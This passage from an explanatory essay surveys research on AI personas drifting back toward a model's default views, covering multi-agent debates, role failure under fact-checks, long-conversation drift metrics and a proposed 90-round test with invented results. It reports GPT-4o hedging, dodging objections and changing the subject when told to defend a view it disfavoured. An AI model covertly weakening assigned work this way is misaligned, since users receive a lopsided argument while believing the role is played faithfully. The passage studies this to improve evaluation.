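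The products add up to 5, and the squared distance between the school and the default is 9 + 4 + 4 = 17. The share is 5/17, so the persona is about 29% of the way from the school to the default.

Not all of that necessarily happened during the conversation. If the persona's first answers were −1, −2 and −1, its share was already 3/17, because the simulation was imperfect from the start. Only the remaining 2/17, or 0.12, is reversion, and even that could be noise. If each answer has a standard deviation of half a point when the question is repeated, the share has a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{17}$, which is also 0.12. Twenty questions with a gap of two points each would reduce the share's standard deviation to about 0.06.

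The share also misses movement in other directions. Suppose the persona softens by one point on bailouts and hardens by one point on the unconditional income. The two changes cancel out and the share is 0, although two of its three positions have changed. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, use the same projection on numerical representations of text, and they add a second number for whatever it leaves out:

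$$\text{off-axis movement} = \frac{\left|(x-s) - \text{share}\times(d-s)\right|}{|d-s|}$$

This comes to 0.34 for the persona whose changes cancel out and 0.18 for the one in the table.

Blandness is harder to detect because it can look like strong reversion. A persona that retreats to 0 on all three questions has a share of 12/17, or 0.71, with off-axis movement of only 0.18, but it may have just stopped taking sides. The tester can tell the difference by including questions on which the model's default is firmly on the opposite side from the school, since blandness would move the persona only as far as the midpoint.

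### Debates with a default participant

Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, measured movement toward a default directly. Their models are now obsolete, but the design is still useful. They had a model write background stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats, with each party's typical views on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A third participant received only the instruction "You are an American", and its answers stood for the model's default views. The debates then ran as follows:

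1. Each participant rated the seriousness of the topic from 0 to 10.
2. The participants took turns to speak, and each could see its own background story and the debate so far.
3. After every round, they rated the topic again. These ratings were probes, fixed test questions that a researcher inserts at chosen points to see what has changed. The researchers kept the answers out of the debate so that they couldn't influence it.
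4. The researchers repeated each debate 40 times with different partisans and averaged the ratings.

With GPT-3.5, the default participant stayed where it was and the partisans moved toward it, mostly in the first round. On three of the topics, the default participant leaned toward the Democrats, and the Republicans moved a lot toward its position. On illegal immigration, it leaned neither way, and both parties moved toward the middle. Neither party's average crossed the default participant's.

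The third participant might have persuaded the other two, so the researchers removed it, but the partisans still moved toward the same views. Pairs of Republicans and pairs of Democrats also became more moderate. People in like-minded groups often become more extreme instead. Taubenfeld and colleagues cite an experiment in England in which groups of Labour supporters and groups of Conservative supporters became more polarised.

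Finally, they changed the default. They had a Republican persona answer 100 political questions 20 times each, trained Mistral 7B on the 2,000 answers, and ran the debates again with the same background stories. All three participants rated climate change as less serious than before and illegal immigration as more serious. Training on a Democrat's answers had the opposite effect.

Taubenfeld and colleagues cite earlier work by Chuang and colleagues, which found that simulated speakers converge on scientifically accurate views. In this experiment, however, the personas became less worried about climate change when training made the model less worried, so they followed the model even when it moved away from the evidence.

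The experiment is less conclusive about what happens during a conversation. Training on Republican answers may have made the network express Republican views in every role from the first rating onward. That would show that the default views and the personas' views have a common source, but not that the default views shift the personas' views during a conversation. The ratings were also self-reported, and they covered how serious a problem was rather than what to do about it.

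*Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues, 2025) extended the design to five newer models and more specific questions, such as whether gun laws should be stricter. A separate judge model, Mistral 7B, scored each statement from 1 to 7. Republican agents again tended to shift toward the neutral agent, whose scores were closer to the Democrats'.

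There were exceptions. In the basic debates on gun laws, the Republican softened at first and then became more opposed than before. When two Republicans debated alone, they did not radicalise each other, and one of them typically dropped its persona and argued the opposite side. Adding a neutral participant kept them closer to their party's views, and on illegal immigration it made them more extreme. Perhaps a partisan stays in role more easily when it has someone to disagree with.

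Bandaru and colleagues also report a "reversion ratio", which measures how far a participant's closing statement returns to its own opening statement, relative to its average in between. A persona that wavers and then recovers has a high reversion ratio but ends with a low reversion share.

### When models converge on each other

Except for the default participant, every speaker in these debates was a model playing a partisan persona and talking to other models. Models in conversation may converge regardless of their default views, which would produce much of the same movement.

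*Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) separates some of these causes. In its experiments, pairs of simulated speakers settle on an opinion that depends on the topic. This opinion is often close to what the model answers when it has no assigned opinion, as Taubenfeld and colleagues would expect. Speakers who start further from that opinion move more, and most of the movement happens in the first round.

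But one model's personas also tended to say yes to a statement even when the researchers negated it. A persona with this tendency would seem to revert to the model's own views on any question that asks whether it supports a policy the model favours by default. Asking half of the questions in negated form exposes the problem.

Ko and Geiping studied convergence between different models. They looked for something like an attractor, a state that a dynamical system tends toward from many starting points, in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. One speaker supported a statement and the other opposed it. When both were copies of the same model, their replies ended up in a region characteristic of that model. This also happened when neither had a side to defend.

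When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than the final replies each gave when debating a copy of itself. One pair ended 68% closer, while another ended slightly further apart. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two-thirds of the way toward its partner's usual endpoint, and Claude Haiku moved about a quarter of the way. Every model moved more in other directions (0.73 to 0.89) than toward its partner's endpoint. Some of that other movement is probably ordinary variation, since the researchers represented each reply by 384 numbers and any two replies differ in many ways.

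Those numbers reflect style as well as opinion. Ko and Geiping also had the models rate their own stance after each turn, and these ratings followed no single pattern. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to drift toward neutrality from both sides. GPT models that had to oppose a statement sometimes ended up more supportive of it. Grok kept its strong stance throughout, even as its replies came to resemble its opponent's. A tester who measured reversion by text similarity could therefore mistake a change in style for a change in stance.

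Current models also differ in this respect. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) reports that groups of simulated speakers always disagreed less after hearing from a mixed panel, but by very different amounts. The speakers simulated by GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 best fit a formula in which each speaker combines other people's opinions with their own starting opinion. Those simulated by Gemini 3.7 Flash best fit a drift of all speakers toward one common point, which is closer to reversion to the model's own views.

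In the same experiments, a control without discussion saw the spread of opinion among GPT-4.1 speakers grow from 0.47 to 0.60. Comparing the spread after discussion with the starting spread therefore understates the effect of discussion on that model. Testers also can't assume that a persona's opinions will stay the same without discussion.

A tester can separate the two explanations by choosing who the persona talks to. Suppose the question is whether the state should own the large banks. The Austrian persona starts at −2, a Marxian one starts at 2, and the model's default is −1.

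| Who takes part | If partners converge | If the default pulls |
|---|---|---|
| Two Austrians | Both stay near −2 | Both move toward −1 |
| An Austrian and a Marxian | They meet near 0 | Both move toward −1 |
| An Austrian with no partner | It stays near −2 | It moves toward −1 |

A debate between two Austrians is the cleanest test because they start out in agreement, so convergence can't explain a shift in their positions. Taubenfeld and colleagues included similar like-minded pairs in their experiment, and these moved toward the model's default views. This is the best evidence that convergence isn't the whole explanation, although it comes from old models and the later debates didn't reproduce it cleanly. With human users, the corresponding problem is usually deference to the user, and writing user messages that express no opinion removes most of it.

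### An advocate and a fact-check

A persona may also leave its role because the facts contradict what the role requires it to say. *When Roles Fail* (Dietrich, 2026) examined a system that assesses political statements with three models, one critical, one balanced and one charitable. The charitable model is supposed to look for what is sound in a statement. It was given a fact-check report and assessed 30 English statements five times each, including the claim that a minimum wage of $20 an hour would reduce poverty without significant job losses. A judge model then labelled each of the 150 texts as critical, balanced or charitable.

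As the advocate, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept the charitable role in all 40 texts on statements it rated largely plausible and in none of the 71 on statements it rated selectively distorted. Dietrich concludes that a model can't keep the role, whatever the prompt, when a statement does badly enough in the fact-check.

The 40 and the 71 come from a prompt that told the advocate to look for a valid core even in statements that the fact-check contradicts, so an instruction to put the fact-check first can't explain the split. An earlier prompt did tell the model that the fact-check always takes precedence, and only 15 of 150 texts were charitable. A model that turned critical under that prompt was following its instructions, so that result is weak evidence of whether it could hold a role. Two prompts are too few to show that no prompt could do better.

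A more serious problem is that the advocate rated the plausibility of the statements itself, in the same run. If it turned against a statement, it would probably also give it a low rating. The perfect split may then be one judgement recorded twice, and it would be more convincing if the ratings came from someone else. (Another table in the paper counts 75 distorted cases instead of 71, which fits the overall rate of 39% better. The number of charitable texts among them is zero either way.)

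Mistral Large did better as the charitable advocate, keeping the role in 67% of the English texts, compared with Claude's 39%. It also kept the role in 31% of its texts on statements it rated as distorted, so not every model is at the floor. But Mistral Large was also the judge, and it had merged the fact-checks into the report the advocates read. Dietrich chose it as judge because it wasn't an advocate in the original system, but that was no longer true once it competed with Claude. Its advantage ranged from 15 to 36 percentage points over four comparisons, and some of that could come from a bias toward its own way of writing. Human labels on a sample of the texts would help show how much.

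The results by topic suggest that facts aren't the only influence. Claude kept its role in about half of the texts on economic policy and on disputed evidence, but in only 18% of those on ideologically charged positions, where facts should matter less. All ten of those positions are usually associated with the American right, such as broad tariffs and photo ID for voters. The low figure could reflect the model's political slant or the factual claims inside the statements. Telling which would require testing ten comparable positions from the left.

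The opposite failure doesn't fit a simple leftward slant, though. Gemini 2.5 Flash, when assigned the critical role, never stayed critical of statements it rated as plausible. In two of five runs, it ended up defending the claim that rent control makes housing less affordable for new tenants, a view that is common among economists and appeals to the free-market right.

#### Four measures of leaving a role

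Dietrich codes critical texts as −1, balanced ones as 0 and charitable ones as 1, and summarises departures from a role in four ways. Of Mistral's 144 English texts, 96 were charitable, 33 were balanced and 15 were critical.

| Measure | Calculation for the charitable role | Value | Drawback for testing a school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Drift Distance | Average distance from the assigned role: (33 × 1 + 15 × 2) / 144 | 0.44 | Ignores direction |
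| Directional Drift Index | The same average with its sign | −0.44 | Opposite movements cancel out |
| Role Drift Index | Severity of the failures alone: (33 × 1 + 15 × 2) / (48 × 2) | 0.66 | A single complete reversal in 150 texts scores 1, the worst value |
| Entropy-based Role Stability | $-\sum p \ln p$ over the shares of the three labels | 0.84 | Always leaving the role in the same way scores 0, the best value |

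The first two differ only for a role in the middle of the scale, since a charitable advocate can drift in just one direction. They would be more informative for the Hayekian view of income support, which lies between two alternatives. None of the four takes the model's default views into account, so they can show that a persona left its role but not that it reverted to those views.

### Keeping the verdict and losing the argument

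A persona can hold its position on every question and still defend it badly. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) found this in an experiment with 616 people in Britain. Most spoke aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The model either had instructions to maintain one of these views if it was tenable or had no assigned view. A control group recorded their opinions without talking to a model.

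With no assigned view, the model moved people 0.37 points toward "not far enough" on an 11-point scale, relative to the control group, which suggests that it leaned that way by default. It moved them 0.96 points toward "not far enough" when it had to defend that view, but only 0.38 points toward "too far" when it had to defend that one.

The transcripts show a difference in how it argued:

| Behaviour | Defending "not far enough" | Defending "too far" |
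|---|---|---|
| Introduced evidence | 98% of conversations | 88% |
| Hedged | 56–66% | 89% |
| Changed the subject to avoid a point | 21–27% | 55% |
| Engaged with the reasons of users who disagreed | 82.7% | 24.5% |

The ranges also cover the conversations without an assigned view. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, coded the transcripts, and its codes matched human coding about 92% of the time on a test sample.

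An Austrian persona might answer −2 on the minimum wage every time but change the subject whenever a user mentions an employer with no local competitors. A reversion share calculated from verdicts would miss this evasion. The tester should therefore also score whether the persona answers the objection and whether it uses the school's own reasons to do so. The tester should then compare these scores with the same model's scores when it defends its default view against an equally strong objection.

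The experiment can't show that the default caused the evasion. It covers only one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired. Good arguments that feminism has gone too far may also be harder to find. The words "if tenable" gave the model some permission to retreat, and a persona whose system prompt assigns it a school without that qualification might argue more firmly.

### When doctrine conflicts with fact

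A persona's shift toward the model's own views is a fault only if the persona should have kept its original position, which is doubtful when the school's position depends on a factual mistake.

There is a good case for representing the school faithfully even where it may be wrong. Someone who asks for an Austrian economist's view wants to know what Austrians think, including their possible errors, and a critic can't examine a doctrine that the model has already corrected. The model's default views are also not a neutral standard of truth. Taubenfeld and colleagues shifted them with less than ten minutes of training, and Frantzi and colleagues warn that a model may argue better for positions close to its training, regardless of their merit. On questions of value, or where the evidence is in dispute, a persona that reverts to the model's default replaces one contestable view with another.

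The case against asserting falsehoods is that people may believe them, even when the model is speaking as a persona. In the voice experiment, the model shifted opinion even toward the view it defended evasively, and users found it about as persuasive then as when it argued well. If an Austrian-school persona gave a false employment figure, an official consulting it about a minimum-wage law could put that figure into the draft.

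However, a model can usually speak faithfully for a school without that figure. Schools of economics mostly disagree about causes and values, so a member can usually accept a number and dispute its explanation. Mises held that statistics can't refute economic theory. A follower of his can accept that employment rose after a minimum wage was introduced and still maintain that it would have risen more without the minimum wage.

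The persona can attribute a doubtful claim to the school rather than assert it or abandon it. Suppose a user cites a sound study of a city where the minimum wage went up and employment didn't fall. The persona would be asserting a falsehood if it denied the finding, and it would reverse its position if it declared minimum wages harmless. It could instead accept the finding and explain that Austrians expect job losses only where the minimum exceeds the market wage, and that they would want to know whether employers cut hours.

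Dietrich asked for something close to this in the second prompt, telling the advocate to acknowledge contradictions honestly and still look for the legitimate concern behind a statement. Claude failed on every distorted statement according to the judge's labels, but those labels record only whether a text legitimises the position, undermines it or stays neutral. A reply that explains a view sympathetically and also says that the facts are against it doesn't clearly fit any of them. Some of the 71 texts may have been reasonable attempts to do both.

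Attribution also has a drawback. A persona that begins every sentence with "Austrians would argue" is describing the school instead of speaking for it, and the philosophers Ye and colleagues interviewed wanted a partner with definite views. It seems better for the persona to speak in its own voice on values and disputed theory, and to attribute only the claims that conflict with well-established facts.

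The tester should leave questions of settled fact out of the reversion share, because movement on them may be a correction. These questions should get two separate scores, one for whether the persona gets the fact right and one for whether it still reports the school's position accurately.

Sound corrections can also show whether a persona changes its position because of the evidence or because it is reverting to the model's default view. The tester prepares pairs of facts, one that counts against the school and one that counts equally against the default view, and presents each fact in separate conversations to the Austrian persona and to the model without a persona. If the persona gives up its position after the first fact but the model without a persona barely changes its position after the second, the evidence alone doesn't explain the persona's change.

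## Measuring drift over long conversations

The debates and pushback tests described so far last twenty turns at most. An official who drafts a minimum-wage law with an Austrian persona might exchange a hundred messages with it in an afternoon, many of them about formatting, summaries and train times. Even though nobody argues with the persona, it may be giving the model's default views by the end. To check for this drift, a tester asks the same linked questions at several points in one long conversation and compares the answers.

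Experiments that follow a school's policy positions over a long conversation are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from studies of fictional characters, personality questionnaires and models with no persona.

### Asking the probes on copies

The obvious method is to ask the probes as part of the conversation. The trouble is that the model then sees its earlier answers.

In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave seven models a 120-item personality test, either with each item in a fresh conversation or with all the earlier items and answers in view. Keeping the history usually made the answers more repeatable. When the researchers changed the order of the options, GPT-4-Turbo gave the same answer in all three runs to 45% of the items without the history and 91% with it. But the history also changed the answers themselves, and the test showed markedly different personalities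 for the two GPT models.

The researchers then rewrote every earlier answer in the history as the middle option, because the models normally chose it for only two or three of the 120 items. The GPT models then chose it 30 to 35 times, and Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B switched to it completely. These are old models, but there is little reason to think that newer ones are unaffected by their own earlier answers.

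If probe answers stay in the conversation history, an Austrian persona that rejects the minimum wage at round 10 may reject it at round 90 only because it is repeating itself, which would hide any drift. The probe answers would also outnumber the rounds of dialogue four to one. With 40 questions at each of ten points, the history of a 90-round dialogue would contain 360 probe answers by the last point.

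To measure drift without affecting the rest of the conversation, a tester can copy the conversation at the chosen point, add one question to the copy, record the answer, and then continue the original without the question. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does something similar, but it puts the conversation so far into a new prompt as a transcript, along with the speaker's background and a multiple-choice question. A tester should instead keep the original format, with the persona's replies as the model's own turns, because a model may treat a transcript differently from its own earlier replies.

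Sandhan and colleagues instead recommend including the history, because real conversations have one. They tested GPT models playing 32 fictional characters and found that keeping earlier test answers in the context raised the share of identical answers over three runs from about 35% to around 50%. But the match with human ratings of the characters hardly improved. GPT-4-Turbo's alignment score rose from 68.6 to 68.9, while random answers scored 67.4. The extra consistency looks mostly like self-repetition. Testing on a copy of the conversation still preserves the realistic history, since the copy contains everything the persona said in the dialogue. The tester only needs to note which probe questions the dialogue has already touched on, because the persona can answer those by repeating itself.

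### Choosing the user, the subject and the control

A scripted user sends the same messages whatever the persona replies, which makes conversations comparable across schools but prevents sensible follow-up questions. A second model can simulate a user who asks them. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tests ordinary assistants with simulated users of this kind, who can also end the conversation when a real user would. Some have a personality, while a neutral version is given only the facts of the task and instructed not to invent preferences. The neutral version suits a test of drift because a user with opinions would push back, making it hard to separate the effect of pushback from that of conversation length.

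Even a neutral second model can influence the model being tested. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) summarises earlier work by Li and colleagues that found significant drift within eight rounds, but Ko and Geiping point out that this was one model chatting with itself. Models in conversation tend to converge, so this design can't separate the effect of conversation length from the effect of the partner. A script is better for the main test, with a few simulated users to check that the result isn't peculiar to the script.

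Drift also depends on the subject of the conversation. *The Assistant Axis*, which tracks how far a default assistant moves from its usual character, found drift most often in conversations about philosophy and therapy, while coding conversations generally stayed stable. If the same forces act on an assigned persona, a model speaking as an economist of the Austrian school should keep the persona better when discussing ideas and be more likely to revert to the default assistant during ordinary tasks. A tester who discusses only economics with the model would then overestimate how stable the persona is.

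Finally, the tester needs a control that receives the same user messages without a persona. It shows the model's default views after 50 or 90 rounds, which may differ from its views at the start. The control has to produce its own replies from the first message, because if the tester only deletes the system prompt from a finished Austrian dialogue, the model can pick up the role from the replies it sees. *ANIMASK* (2026), which has models act out characters in simulated stories, found that without the persona description, the model at first inferred the character from the scenes already played and only later moved away from it.

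### Eight fictional characters over a hundred rounds

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest test of this kind. It ran dialogues of more than 100 rounds with seven models: two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron, plus Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models played eight fictional characters, including Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast*, the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. The system prompt emphatically instructed the model to stay in character even if a user asked directly whether it was an AI. A ninth condition had no persona.

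There were two kinds of scripted dialogue. In the interview-style dialogues, the user asked the character about its childhood, values and ambitions. In the task-oriented ones, the user sent requests that real people had made to chatbots, such as a recipe for shortbread or a four-day trip to Lyon. Each dialogue ran twice, with the messages in a different order each time, which made 36 dialogues per model.

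Generating a new long dialogue for every test question would have cost far too much. Luz de Araujo and colleagues instead cut each finished dialogue at $n = 10$ evenly spaced points,

$$k_i = \left\lfloor \frac{i \cdot t}{n-1} \right\rfloor, \qquad i = 0, 1, \dots, n-1,$$

where $t$ is the number of rounds and the brackets mean rounding down. The first cut is an empty history and the last is the whole dialogue. They placed each of these beginnings in front of every question in five test sets. Two sets measured the character's personality and its answers to questions about its own life, two measured how well the model followed instructions, and one measured whether it refused harmful requests. A judge model also rated the replies within the dialogues for knowledge of the character's background, for style and for staying in character.

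#### Fidelity falls toward the baseline

All three ratings fell as the dialogues went on. In the task-oriented dialogues, they were significantly lower by round 7 and never recovered. In the interviews, they became significantly lower only in the final rounds. Even the longest dialogue filled less than three quarters of the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so a full context window didn't cause the decline.

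The characters also became more like the baseline, the model without a persona. Their scores on a Big Five personality test moved from the characters' reference scores toward the baseline's, especially after ordinary tasks. The researchers also looked for word combinations that distinguish a character's replies from the baseline's, and found 41% fewer after a full dialogue than at the start. Luz de Araujo and colleagues conclude that the models regress to their default behaviour rather than becoming erratic.

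This would be the kind of reversion that matters for a school, but these measures cover personality traits, background knowledge, tone and whether the model admits to being an AI. None of them covers positions on policy, and Gaston has no view on a question such as bank reserves. The experiment can show that a model stops sounding like Gaston, but not whether an Austrian persona that stops sounding like Mises also stops agreeing with him.

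#### Playing a role costs some accuracy

At the start, the personas followed general instructions less well than the baseline. In the interviews, this gap closed as the personas weakened. In the task-oriented dialogues, both the personas and the baseline improved for a while and then got worse. Without a control of equal length, the later decline would have looked like an effect of the personas.

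The personas were less accurate than the baseline in most rounds on a second set of instructions, which had exact requirements such as using four different conjunctions. They also complied with more harmful requests than the baseline at first, but by the end they refused about as many as it did. A developer who monitors only helpfulness and safety could therefore see scores improve while the persona disappears.

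#### How far to trust the judge

One of the researchers rated 250 items by hand to check the judge model, and their ratings agreed with a kappa of 0.65. If chance alone would produce agreement on half the items, this means they agreed on 82.5%.

Agreement varied widely around the average. Kappa was 0.96 for spotting refusals, 0.44 for questions about the character's life and only 0.12 for general instructions. Luz de Araujo and colleagues attribute the last figure to pairs of answers that were equally good or equally bad, which forced an arbitrary choice. The drop in accuracy is better established for instructions with exact requirements, because a program checked those. On the five-point ratings of the dialogues, the judge and the human gave the same score 64% of the time and were within one point 94% of the time. The ratings are therefore precise enough to show a trend over many replies,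 but not to judge a single reply.

Testers should report agreement separately for each kind of label, because a judge that recognises refusals almost perfectly may still be poor at deciding whether a qualified sentence about wages reflects Austrian economics.

### Do larger models drift more?

In the same experiment, larger models lost less fidelity than smaller ones, but even the largest lost a significant amount. An earlier study, *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2024), reached the opposite conclusion. It had pairs of identical models discuss 36 personal themes taken from a psychology experiment on closeness between strangers. After themes 12, 24 and 36, each model filled in 14 questionnaires, which gave 40 scores for personality, relationships, motivation and emotion. A score counted as stable if it showed no statistically significant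 change.

Llama 3.1 8B kept 23 of the 40 scores stable, compared with 6 and 7 for the versions with 70 and 405 billion parameters and 5 for GPT-4o. But the small models had often declined to discuss the themes, saying they were AIs, while the large ones invented memories and feelings that stayed in the conversation history and shaped later answers. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the small models were stable partly because they hadn't taken part in the discussions. None of the nine models had a persona in this part of the study, so the scores don't measure drift from an assigned character.

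GPT-4o kept 2 scores stable with a goal-oriented persona and 6 with an emotionally sensitive one. The largest Llama kept 16 and 10, respectively. (The paper's text reverses the two Llama figures given in its table.) Llama's rise from 7 without a persona may not be real, because the persona runs used half as many conversations. With less data, fewer changes reach significance, so more scores count as stable. Noisy answers have the same effect. A tester should therefore measure the size of each change and give an interval for it, instead of counting the scores with no significant change.

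The two studies measured different things, and the models they tested are now outdated. The later study is the better guide for testing a model that speaks for a school of thought, because it compares each persona with its assigned character and with a baseline.

Some personas don't fade. In *ANIMASK*, scores for the characters' knowledge, relationships and traits averaged between 87 and 96 out of 100 over whole stories, and the median trend was flat for all six models. This fits the milder losses in the interview-style dialogues, since a model has to keep playing the character in both stories and interviews. Despite the high scores, the persona didn't always determine what the character did. In roughly a quarter of decisions, the action that fit the role differed from the one the model would have chosen without it. In those cases, five of the models followed the persona 54% to 68% of the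 time, and Gemini followed it 36% of the time.

### Loss of manner and loss of position

*The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) distinguishes stylistic stability, which is keeping a recognisable tone and register, from semantic stability, which is keeping the same positions on facts and values. Either can fail without the other. Invented answers to a question about the minimum wage show the four possibilities:

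| | Keeps the position | Loses the position |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps the manner** | "No decree can make an hour's work worth more than it is. Some of these cleaners will be sent home." | "Wages are signals, as we have taught since Menger, and a moderate legal minimum sends a useful one." |
| **Loses the manner** | "A minimum wage above the market level is likely to reduce employment among low-paid workers." | "The evidence is mixed, but a carefully set minimum wage can help low-paid workers." |

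The top-right answer does the most harm, because a user who sees the school's vocabulary has no reason to suspect that the answer no longer reflects the school's conclusions. The bottom-left answer is harmless for someone who wants an Austrian assessment of a draft law.

Common measures of drift mix the two. *SPASM* (2026) asks the same questions before the conversation and again at turn $t$, turns each answer into a list of numbers called an embedding, and computes

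$$\text{drift} = 1 - \cos\left(E(A^{(0)}),\, E(A^{(t)})\right),$$

where $A^{(0)}$ and $A^{(t)}$ are the two answers and $E$ is the embedding. As with text similarity in the debates between models, a change of style alone can score as a large drift, while the insertion of a "not" may barely register. The style rating in *Persistent Personas?* has a similar difficulty. Its instructions ask the judge how well a reply reflects the character's personality and values in content as well as tone, so one number covers both.

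The tester can measure drift in the persona's positions separately from drift in its manner. To measure positions, the tester asks the persona for a verdict and its main reason, and a second model rewrites the answer in neutral prose, without names or catchphrases, before the judge labels it. To measure manner, the tester uses requests that involve no policy, such as a note thanking a colleague for lunch, and has the judge rate only the voice. The judge shouldn't know which round any answer comes from.

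Some evidence suggests that values can drift as well as manner. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) measured how simulated fictional characters rank basic values. With Mixtral-8x7B, an early open model, the characters' rankings moved closer to the model's neutral ranking as the conversations grew longer. Values are nearer to policy positions than tone is. However, this evidence comes from one old model, and the neutral ranking was measured without any conversation, so it is unknown whether that ranking would have shifted too.

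A persona's answers to probes can also differ from its behavior in conversation. *Stable Personas* (2026) scored simulated people for ADHD symptoms, using both their own questionnaire answers and an observer's ratings. One version of the high-symptom persona averaged 30.1 by self-report and 20.7 by observation. A persona might similarly say it opposes minimum wages when asked, then recommend one in a briefing. The tester should therefore include some tasks that require the persona to take a position without directly asking for it.

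### Persuasion and incidental reading

The content of a long conversation may matter more than its length. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, compared deliberate persuasion with exposure not intended to persuade. They asked models with no persona the same question before and after the models completed an activity.

In the deliberate part, two models from different companies either debated each other or spent ten rounds in which one tried to persuade the other. The questions were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raise safety concerns, chosen because one model would answer and the other would refuse. In the incidental part, a model read up to 80,000 words by or about a political figure, or researched the subject on the web, and then answered 51 political survey questions. Half of the 14 subjects leaned conservative and half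 progressive.

| Share of stated answers that changed | Debate | Persuasion with information | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0% | 9.5% |

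Persuasion changed more answers than reading did in every model tested with both, but the persuasion and reading results in the table come from different questions. A model's answers may be less stable on a borderline safety request than on gun control. The percentages also count every changed answer, including those that would have changed if the question had just been repeated.

Geng and colleagues found that reading a text moved the stated answers toward its politics. For Grok 4, progressive texts lowered the share of conservative answers by 15.2 points, and conservative texts raised it by 2.2. Both shifts are well below the 27.2% of its answers that changed, so many of the changes must have cancelled out. Grok 4 only read the texts during the experiment, and a new conversation would start without them, although AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a popular account by the paper's first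 author, describes it as having been trained on conservative philosophy.

GPT-5 moved by an average of 29 points on a scale from 0 to 100 in the debates. This measure counts any movement away from the model's starting side, so a retreat from 80 to a neutral 50 counts as 30 points of persuasion. Some of the apparent change of belief may therefore be a shift toward bland, neutral answers.

Two further results matter for designing a long test. In the persuasion experiments, the models' stated answers changed within the first few rounds, while the actions they chose kept changing as the conversation grew. Hiding the sentences most relevant to a question didn't consistently weaken the effect of reading a long text. The text's general slant apparently matters more than its statements on the topic, although Geng and colleagues say the mechanism is unclear. If a user asks an Austrian persona to summarise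 a long Keynesian report on trade, the persona's answers about wages could change too.

### A 90-round test of an Austrian persona

The cutting method is easy to adapt to a model that speaks for a school of thought. The tester writes 90 user messages in nine blocks of ten, each block on one topic. In the harder version, the blocks are ordinary tasks such as recipes, spreadsheet formulas and travel plans. The tester runs the dialogue once with the blocks in one order and once with the order reversed. The cause is probably the topic if the persona weakens after the same block in both runs, and the length of the conversation if it weakens after the same number of rounds.

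The tester then cuts each dialogue at rounds 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 90, and asks each of 40 linked questions on a separate copy. That makes

$$40 \text{ questions} \times 10 \text{ cuts} \times 2 \text{ orders} = 800 \text{ answers}$$

per school. The control without a persona needs another 800, which can serve for every school, so testing an Austrian and a Marxian takes 2,400 answers. At round 0 both orders have the same empty history. The 40 pairs of answers there are a free measure of noise.

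Invented results could look like this, with 80 answers at each cut and a separate rating of voice from 1 to 5:

| Round | Persona: Austrian verdict | Persona: Austrian verdict and reason | Persona: voice | Control: Austrian verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 68 | 4.6 | 22 |
| 30 | 70 | 60 | 3.4 | 23 |
| 60 | 66 | 47 | 2.6 | 21 |
| 90 | 58 | 36 | 2.3 | 24 |

The persona's voice drifts first, then its reasons, and its verdicts last. By round 60, the persona still reaches an Austrian verdict in 66 of 80 answers but supports it with an Austrian reason in only 47, so an objection would probably defeat its position more easily than at the start. The control's answers hardly change, so the model's default views haven't shifted. To see whether the persona replaced its lost Austrian verdicts with the default ones or with others, the tester computes the reversion share at each cut, using the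 control's answers at the same cut.

The drop from 72 to 58 of the 80 answers is 17.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 29 points if the answers are treated as independent. They aren't independent, because all 80 answers at a cut depend on two dialogues, and one odd reply at round 12 can affect the rest of its dialogue. Extra money is better spent on more dialogues than on more questions.

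Cuts every ten rounds also miss the beginning, where much of the drift may happen. The fictional characters had drifted by round 7 of the task-oriented dialogues, and Luz de Araujo and colleagues note that their dialogues are longer than 99.99% of the conversations in a large collection of real chats. Additional cuts at rounds 3 and 6 require 160 more answers per school and cover the lengths that most users reach. The onset of drift also varies by model. *ContextEcho* (2026) found that in long coding sessions some default assistants drifted almost at once and others only after tens of steps.

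The probes may still overstate how well the persona holds. A question about central banks raises the subject named in the system prompt, and this alone could make the model answer as an Austrian economist for one turn. A few hidden probes help, such as a request at round 60 to draft a newsletter item on hotel pay. The judge then records whether the draft treats a minimum wage as harmful to the cleaners, beneficial to them, or a matter on which experts differ.

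A separate variant is needed to test whether the model's views shift after it reads a political text incidentally. At round 40, the user asks for a summary of a long report that argues for a higher minimum wage. In a second version of the dialogue, the report argues against a higher minimum wage, and in a third, the text is about bridge maintenance. All three texts are the same length. Any shift that also appears after the bridge text comes from length or noise, and only the additional shift after the wage reports can come from their politics.

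## What changes inside the model when a persona slips

The 90-round test can show when an Austrian persona starts to favour a minimum wage, but not why. The cause matters because a remedy for one cause may do nothing about another. Researchers have suggested that the model gives too little weight to a system prompt far back in the conversation, that its internal state moves toward that of the default assistant, or that the persona remains in the conversation as information but the model no longer speaks as that persona. The evidence comes from chatbots with instructions about format and mood, open models playing stock characters, and a personal assistant called Paul, none of which speaks for a school of thought.

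### Attention and activations

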